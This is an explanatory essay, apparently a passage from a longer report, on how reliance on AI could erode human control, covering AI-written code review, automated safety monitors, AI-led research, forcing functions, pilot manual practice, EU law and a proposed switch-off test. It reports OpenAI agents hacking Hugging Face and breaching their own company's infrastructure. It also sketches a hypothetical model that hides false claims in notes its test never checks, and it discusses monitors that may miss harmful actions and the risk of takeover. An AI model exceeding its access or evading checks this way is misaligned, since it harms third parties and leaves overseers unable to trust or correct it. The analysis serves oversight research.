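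AI could also help people keep control. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* points out that institutions already make terrible mistakes without AI. They ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. An assistant that served a voter's interests could warn her that a new law would weaken her influence, and explain it in terms she understood. The *intelligence curse* essays propose spreading AI widely and eventually aligning it with individual users, so that everyone has some control in an economy run by AI.

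This would help most with complexity, because good assistants could make institutions easier to understand, and it would help with comfort if they sometimes encouraged people to think for themselves. Competition is harder to address, because each of the ten companies in the layoff example could have an honest assistant that predicted the disaster and still advised its own company to automate. To prevent the disaster, the assistants would have to help the companies reach an agreement, check that everyone was keeping it, and persuade a government to enforce it. AI might make each of these steps easier, but nobody has shown that it can get rivals, especially rival armies, to hold back when each gains by cheating.

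Agreement to restrain AI would be easier if countries lost little by it, but nobody knows how much they would lose. Christiano expects states that restrain AI to fall behind rapidly, both economically and militarily. If one country restrains AI and grows by 2 per cent a year while its rival grows by 2.5 per cent, then after 30 years the rival's economy will be about 16 per cent larger than if both had grown at the same rate. Many voters might accept that gap to keep control. If the rival instead grows by 5 per cent, its economy will be about 2.4 times as large as it would have been with equal growth, and the cautious country may have trouble justifying its decision or defending itself.

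## Could developers who rely on weaker AI lose control of a superintelligence?

Gradual disempowerment requires changes across a whole economy, and voters may resist them. But humans could also lose control of a superintelligence if just the staff of the companies building it became dependent on weaker AI. The companies most likely to build one already use weaker AI to write, test and judge stronger AI.

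This route also avoids the main objection to link 6, that a superintelligence would get its way whether or not people depended on weaker AI. Developers' dependence matters earlier, while they are still training the system. If they accept a faulty check then, they may end up with a superintelligence that works against them, whereas a better check would have led them to change the training.

### How the chain would work

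Suppose a company is training a new model and wants to know whether it ever falsely claims to have fixed a bug. An engineer asks the company's current model, which is weaker, to write a test. The test looks for false claims in the new model's final report but not in the notes it leaves for other agents. A second copy of the current model reviews the test and misses this gap. A third copy runs the test, reads 40,000 transcripts and proposes a change to the training, after which the measured rate of false claims falls from 3 per cent to almost nothing. The head of safety gets a two-page summary, asks sensible questions, gets good answers and approves the model.

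The new training may have taught the model to be honest or to put its false claims in the notes, and she can't tell which from the summary. The company then has the new model write the tests for the next one. After three or four rounds, the company would be calling models safe based on the results of tests that no human had followed, run by models that had passed similar tests themselves.

Companies have gone furthest with the first step, having AI write code. AI review is now routine at Anthropic, and AI agents have done some alignment research. No company has said it lets AI decide whether a successor is safe.

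### Who reads the code?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes to Claude more than 80 per cent of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do.

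The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but people reading at the same speed would still need eight times as long to check all the code. The company says human review has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer is an improvement, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

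A second reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 serious bugs and a human reviewer catches 70. An AI reviewer that also catches 70 per cent, independently of the human, would leave about nine. If it missed exactly the bugs that the human missed, all 30 would remain. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when Claude both writes and reviews the code, because a blind spot that led it to write a bug could also keep it from noticing the bug.

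In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said she would like companies to report the fraction of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She thinks this would show how much companies defer to AI as well as how capable it is. Anthropic's 80 per cent figure covers only the writing.

Anthropic also says its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be checking less closely. The company's measure of success does not fully separate the two. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did the task without needing corrections, so a session with an error that nobody noticed could count as a success. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Lax checking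 is unlikely to explain most of that rise, because Claude has also improved on tests that don't depend on anyone noticing errors. In one, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the program must still pass fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

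Some staff have noticed what they are giving up. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that programmers who rely on AI like this may also learn less from the work, but even those who keep their skills can't review code they don't have time to read.

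Reliance can also grow because a company changes a setting. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code from 14 August 2026 for subscribers to several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, approves most actions. Subscribers who didn't change the setting began delegating more that day, whether or not they trusted Claude more.

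### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

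Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The public may therefore also come to depend partly on AI to learn how much work companies delegate to it.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though this figure doesn't measure how much they achieved. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more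 than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

OpenAI also says that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen because researchers ask agents instead, and one team has stopped holding sessions. This is a very small example of link 5. If the agents became unavailable, a researcher whose experiment kept crashing would have one fewer place to get help.

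Newer evidence comes from outside the companies. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, but that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

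We can use these estimates to make a rough guess at how much Anthropic would slow down if it gave up AI. If the old pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without it would be about 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent. If the present pace is really 1.3, the loss would be about 18 per cent, and if it is 3, about 53 per cent. The old pace already included some help from AI, so working entirely by hand would be slower still. Anthropic could survive such a slowdown, but it would be hard to accept while rivals kept using AI.

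Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

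Developers seem unsure how much AI is doing for them. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that AI was making their labour only about 1.55 times as fast. In informal polls in October, staff put the figure at about 12, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic's August risk report said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later judged that the public version of this report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR had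 complained that the previous risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. A company that underestimates its reliance on AI may put too little effort into checking the AI's work.

### Fifty cases a week

With this much delegation, people can review only a small part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A separate system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human.

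Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see about one in every one or two million transcripts through this channel. Staff also see the work of agents they direct themselves, but this channel works well only if the automated systems pick the right 50 cases, as in the example of the person merged with an AI.

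The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitor misses them. Developers could test this by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor stops, much as researchers planted wrong suggestions among the radiologists' mammograms.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Delegating AI development to AI would be less worrying if each generation of AI also helped to align and control the next. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan for this. When AI starts to automate AI research, she would like companies to move as much of its labour as possible from making AI more capable to protective work, such as alignment research and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

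Many people who worry about AI find this plan absurd because it uses the source of the problem to solve it. Cotra points out that people have often used technology this way. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police use cars too. Computers allow hacking, and defenders also use them to monitor for it. Another argument for the plan is practical: if AI makes capabilities advance several times faster, human safety researchers working at their old speed will fall behind, and AI may be the only source of labour that can keep up.

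The best evidence that delegation can help comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Its researchers gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in alignment, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of a gap each method recovered, between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If those figures were 60 and 80 per cent, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent over a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

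The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which let them judge the agents' methods without following every experiment. They could calculate the ceiling only because they had the correct answers. With a superintelligence, there may be no correct answers to compare its work with, which is when companies would most need a method like this.

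The plan could also fail because nobody carries it out. Cotra thinks the useful period, when AI can do the research but isn't yet uncontrollable, may last a year or less. Wiblin noted when introducing the interview that no company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect, and competition would give each of them a reason to delay. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the figures are conservative, because the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Some safety research also needs people more than computers. Even so, a 12 per cent share for safety leaves about seven times as much computing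 power for other work.

### When is it reasonable to hand over judgment?

Cotra writes that if people check all of the AI's work, they slow everything down, but if they don't, they may "hand the AIs the power to take over". Lange's rule that people should not defer by default to a system outside the area where it has proved reliable offers some help. Claude has a good record of making training code run faster, but no one, including Claude, has a record of judging whether a system more capable than any before it is safe.

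To test Claude's judgment in research, Anthropic found 129 moments at which researchers working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the human had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the human's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude would have improved many of her bad decisions but given up many of her good ones. To do better, she would have to know at the time which of her decisions were bad, and she usually learns that only later.

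Some safety work is much easier to delegate to AI because people can check the results. If an AI reports that a new model deleted a log to hide a mistake, a person can replay the session and confirm it. But if the AI reports that it searched for such behaviour and found none, the person has to trust that it looked in the right places and reported honestly. Companies could therefore let AI search for problems long before they had good reason to let it declare a model safe. In practice the two tasks tend to overlap, because someone eventually has to decide that the search has gone on long enough.

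If each generation of AI checks the next, the overall risk depends heavily on whether the checking improves. Suppose each handover has a 5 per cent chance of letting a serious flaw through unnoticed. The chance that ten handovers let none through is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each generation checks better and halves the risk, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real handovers would get safer or more dangerous.

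Anthropic says that models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed. It says that the occasional misalignment in today's models might instead become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It adds that people might not build the tools needed to tell which of these is happening. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without human help.

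### If superintelligence comes soon, or late

Recursive self-improvement is AI designing and building its own successor without human help. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts it less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In October 2025, Cotra expected that in the early 2030s AI would become better than the best human experts at any task they can do from a computer.

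Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and some economists expect it to add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, found that specialists disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was. Some saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from early 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's later report weakens that view, but it isn't a forecast of superintelligence. The index it used covers easily verified tasks, and METR itself warns, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

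People also mean different things by the same forecast. Cotra recalls a panel of about ten people where seven or eight agreed that AI would do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight panelists also thought it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they gave a much weaker definition.

If superintelligence arrives before about 2030, most of the slower links will have little time to form. The analysts in the invented budget office took five years to stop checking individual lines, and Neuralink doesn't aim to start implanting healthy people until 2030. Many employers already expect their staff to use AI every week, but using it weekly is far from being unable to work without it.

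Dependence forms much faster inside AI companies. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent in about 15 months. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If superintelligence arrives soon, developers' dependence would be a larger part of the problem, and may be the only kind that has time to matter. Developers would probably still have most of their skills, since many of the people who built models by hand would still work at these companies, but they wouldn't have time to read all the code and results arriving each month.

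If superintelligence takes decades, every stage of gradual dependence has time to happen. The public could form habits, students could miss out on skills, and institutions could rebuild themselves around AI. Developers would also have longer to study each generation before relying on it to build the next, and to find ways of checking work they can't follow line by line. But the extra time would only help if they used it for that, and it wouldn't make a company safer if it kept merging whatever its AI reviewer approved.

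There is some evidence that developers can still stop work on their models. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in a week, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. OpenAI says this fits with researchers moving some of their work to models that the restrictions didn't cover.

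## Can dependence be kept reversible?

OpenAI's researchers could partly replace Astra with other models, but doing without AI altogether would be much harder. Relying on AI threatens long-term control only if people can't stop when they want to, so the main test of any safeguard is whether it preserves their ability to stop.

The invented budget office can stop using its assistant if someone notices when the assistant goes wrong, the staff can still build a budget themselves by June, and the auditors and lenders will accept that budget. An office that met these conditions could hand over most of its work and still be in control. If it failed to meet any of them, it could pursue only the goals its assistant served, so it would lack the ability to change goals, one of Chin and colleagues' four requirements of control.

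### Making people think first

People are more likely to notice an AI's errors if they have to think before accepting its answer. Designs that make them do so are called cognitive forcing functions. Doctors used them before AI, as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

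When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people with a forcing function and 49 per cent for people with no AI. The forcing functions therefore removed less than half of the harm from bad suggestions.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without). Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on these figures. A manager who cared only about average accuracy would have no reason to use forcing, but it is more useful to someone who wants people to be able to cope when the AI fails.

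Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They said they would like to use them slightly less than the plain ones, though that difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so their ratings were a poor guide to how well it protected them from its mistakes.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase their mental load. But participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed, so a company that chose between the two designs by user ratings would have chosen the less effective one. Asking both kinds of question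 may have been worse than asking one.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgments, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing may even make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A doctor who has to dismiss a warning on every screen may stop reading them.

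A newer design lets people discuss a task with AI but doesn't let it write for them until they have done some thinking. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week and then, without AI help, look for errors in AI-written passages. In one group, the AI would write text only after the participant had stated a position and an argument for it. Text copied from the AI made up 27 per cent of this group's essays on average, compared with 47 per cent for people with an ordinary chatbot. The people who had to give an argument first spent about five minutes longer writing and about five minutes less checking the passages, so their total time was almost the same.

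But they were not significantly better at finding the errors. Another group got access to AI writing on the same schedule, regardless of what they had written, and copied about as little. So delay alone may have been enough to reduce copying.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that design can protect people's ability to work without AI. In its experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave complete answers only if they explicitly asked. Between problems, some of them saw a message about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their learning. Those who saw the message asked for complete answers less often and did better on the test.

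| Test problems solved without AI (%) | No message | Message about AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 62 | 67 |
| Practised with AI and a reward for using it less | 58 | 64 |
| Practised without AI | 65 | – |

The message brought people back to roughly the level of those who had never had AI, though the improvement was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. The reward reduced how often people used the assistant, but didn't significantly change how often they asked for complete answers or their test scores. Shaw and Nave had tested payment and feedback only together. In this study, only the feedback worked, though it was about people's use of AI rather than whether their answers were right.

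AI alone caused no significant loss of skill in this experiment. Fewer than 40 per cent of people with the plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, and Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask was itself a small obstacle. If they are right, a very simple change to an assistant could prevent some loss of skill, at least over one practice session.

### Practice without automation

Pilots also practise with the automation switched off. In January 2013 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, issued a safety alert after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA said autopilots had made flying safer, but warned that using them continuously does not reinforce manual skills and could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble.

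The FAA's first alert recommended that pilots fly by hand when their workload is low. According to NBAA (2013), an American business aviation association, this includes cruising outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. In May 2017, a second alert asked airlines to include manual flying in their operating policies and ground training, and to reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks. Crews were to weigh the risks when choosing when to fly by hand (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). These alerts are not regulations, as Air Facts Journal points out, so airlines can ignore them without breaking a rule.

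The 2017 alert refers readers to a NASA study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, which Casner and colleagues published in 2014. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

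The study came before the second alert and doesn't show whether the FAA's advice works, but it does suggest what people should practise. An analyst who builds one department's budget by hand every month, but copies the assistant's assumptions about wages and snowfall, is practising arithmetic rather than the judgment she needs. Practising only in quiet conditions may also leave people unprepared for a crisis, when they are most likely to have to take over.

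Practicing a task by hand takes time, and people may do it worse than the machine while they practice. Airlines can limit the risk by using simulators and having a second pilot in the cockpit. They also have an obvious reason to pay for practice, because an autopilot can disconnect in flight and leave the pilots in charge. People whose budgeting assistant has worked every day for five years have had nothing similar to remind them that they may need to do the work themselves.

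### Assistants that discourage dependence

AI companies could also train assistants not to encourage dependence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. The constitution also says Claude should care whether people who come to it for emotional support have other sources of support. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has discouraged behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

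It is harder to find out whether models follow these policies. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that support human agency, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. The paper advises against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or an objective measure of agency. The benchmark predates the constitution and doesn't test either company's policy wording, so it can't show whether today's models comply.

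Dependence might become irreversible even if an assistant perfectly follows each user's considered wishes. Each of the eight analysts in the budget office could decide, after reflection, that she would rather have the forecast than learn to build it. Each decision would be reasonable for the analyst who made it, but soon nobody in the office could build a forecast, even though the city needs someone who can. Someone responsible for the whole office would have to tell the assistant, or the analysts, that some analysts must keep learning to build forecasts.

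### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on them too much, and can disregard or override their output and stop them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

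Being wary of AI is a weak defence against its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which an intervention made people trust AI less as a source of information but didn't stop its false claims from influencing their reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Rules about interfaces and accountability might therefore help more than warnings.

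The right to override a system also doesn't give anyone the ability to work without it. Under Article 14, an employer needs staff who can reject the AI's ranking of job applicants, but it does not have to show that they could fill its vacancies if the AI were unavailable for a month. A city's budget assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover it. *The Right to Friction*, one contributor's proposal on a European Commission website, argues that the Act overlooks harm that builds up over thousands of interactions. The proposal offers little evidence of how large that harm is, but it is right that Article 14 requires oversight of particular systems and does not require anyone to measure an organisation's dependence over time.

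### A switch-off test

An organisation could measure its dependence on AI by planting known errors in the AI's work, counting how many its staff catch, and then switching the AI off for a set period. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that people's judgment can erode unnoticed until they have to work without AI. A planned switch-off lets the organisation discover any such erosion at a time it chooses.

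Suppose the budget office runs the test in its first year with the assistant and again in its fourth. Over an ordinary month, the head of the office secretly plants 20 serious errors in the assistant's drafts. She keeps a list so that she can remove any the analysts miss before the drafts reach the council. Then, well before the June deadline, she switches the assistant off for four weeks and has the staff build departmental budgets by hand. She checks the quality of their work by having them forecast another city's spending for a past year and comparing the forecasts with what that city actually spent.

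| Invented results | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Weeks of relearning before the staff produce acceptable budgets | 1 | 3 |
| Departmental budgets finished per week after that | 4 | 2 |
| Average error in unaided forecasts (%) | 4 | 9 |

The city has 40 departments. If the staff need *r* weeks to relearn the work and then finish *v* budgets a week, the job takes *r* + 40/*v* weeks. In the first year this is 1 + 40/4, or 11 weeks. If the council abandoned the assistant 12 weeks before the deadline, the office would finish with a week to spare. In the fourth year it would need 3 + 40/2, or 23 weeks. Even if relearning brought the staff back to four budgets a week, they would need 13 weeks and miss the deadline.

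The office's ordinary results might not reveal any of this. Suppose the assistant made 50 serious errors in the first year's budget but has improved and makes only 20 in the fourth year's. If analysts catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, they miss 15 of the 50 in the first year (30 per cent) and 14 of the 20 in the fourth (70 per cent). The finished budgets are about as good as before, so nobody outside the office has reason to complain. But the analysts now miss most of the assistant's errors, so if it got worse, most of the added errors would end up in the finished budgets.

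The test could easily mislead. With only 20 planted errors, a fall from 14 to 12 could be chance. Analysts who know when the errors are coming will look harder than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones the assistant really makes. The office would also have to block other chatbots during the switch-off, because in Shen and Tamkin's pilots many people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The hand-made budgets should also go to the auditors and lenders, because if their systems reject anything that isn't in the assistant's format, the city can't stop using the assistant, however skilled its analysts are.

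A test only measures dependence, so the office needs to decide beforehand what it will do about a bad result. It might set a limit of 12 weeks for doing the whole job without AI. If the job took longer than that in a test, the analysts would build a quarter of the budgets by hand each year until they could meet the limit again.

### Who would keep the limits in place?

Eight analysts who each work 46 weeks a year supply 368 weeks of work. A four-week switch-off affects 32 of those weeks, or about 9 per cent. The city can choose to accept that, but a private company might lose customers to a rival that skips the test. If the AI fails badly enough to justify the practice once in 20 years, the careful company has higher costs and no benefit in the other 19.

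Assistants that make people think face the same problem. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects that doctors and judges may tolerate the extra effort, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand it, even if it improves their decisions. An AI company could offer a more demanding mode, but the people who need it most may be the least likely to turn it on. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people asked for complete answers more often if they were less confident or said they got less enjoyment from thinking.

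A rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of skipping the test. But governments compete too, and a country might weaken its rules if it thought they were driving AI companies abroad or slowing its economy.

The people who set the limits also use AI. A council deciding whether to pay for a switch-off test would probably ask its assistant how much staff time it would take. The assistant could accurately answer that the test would take 32 weeks of staff time and that the budgets have been fine for years. But this answer would leave out the skills that nobody has measured, and councillors who have never seen a budget prepared by hand may not think to ask about them.

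AI developers have a more serious version of this problem. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. It calls for research into verifying such oversight, but adds that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If a company's engineers use AI to plant the errors, review the code and count how many errors the reviewers caught, they learn little about how well they could manage without it.

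Setting limits early would help, while people who can do the work by hand are still around to say what a reasonable limit is. The limits could also apply automatically, so that a test went ahead unless the council voted to cancel it. An outside team could run the tests, as long as its members didn't depend on the same AI. Ten cities could share the cost of a small team that still built budgets by hand, but each city would have to let the team build some of its real budgets to give it regular practice.
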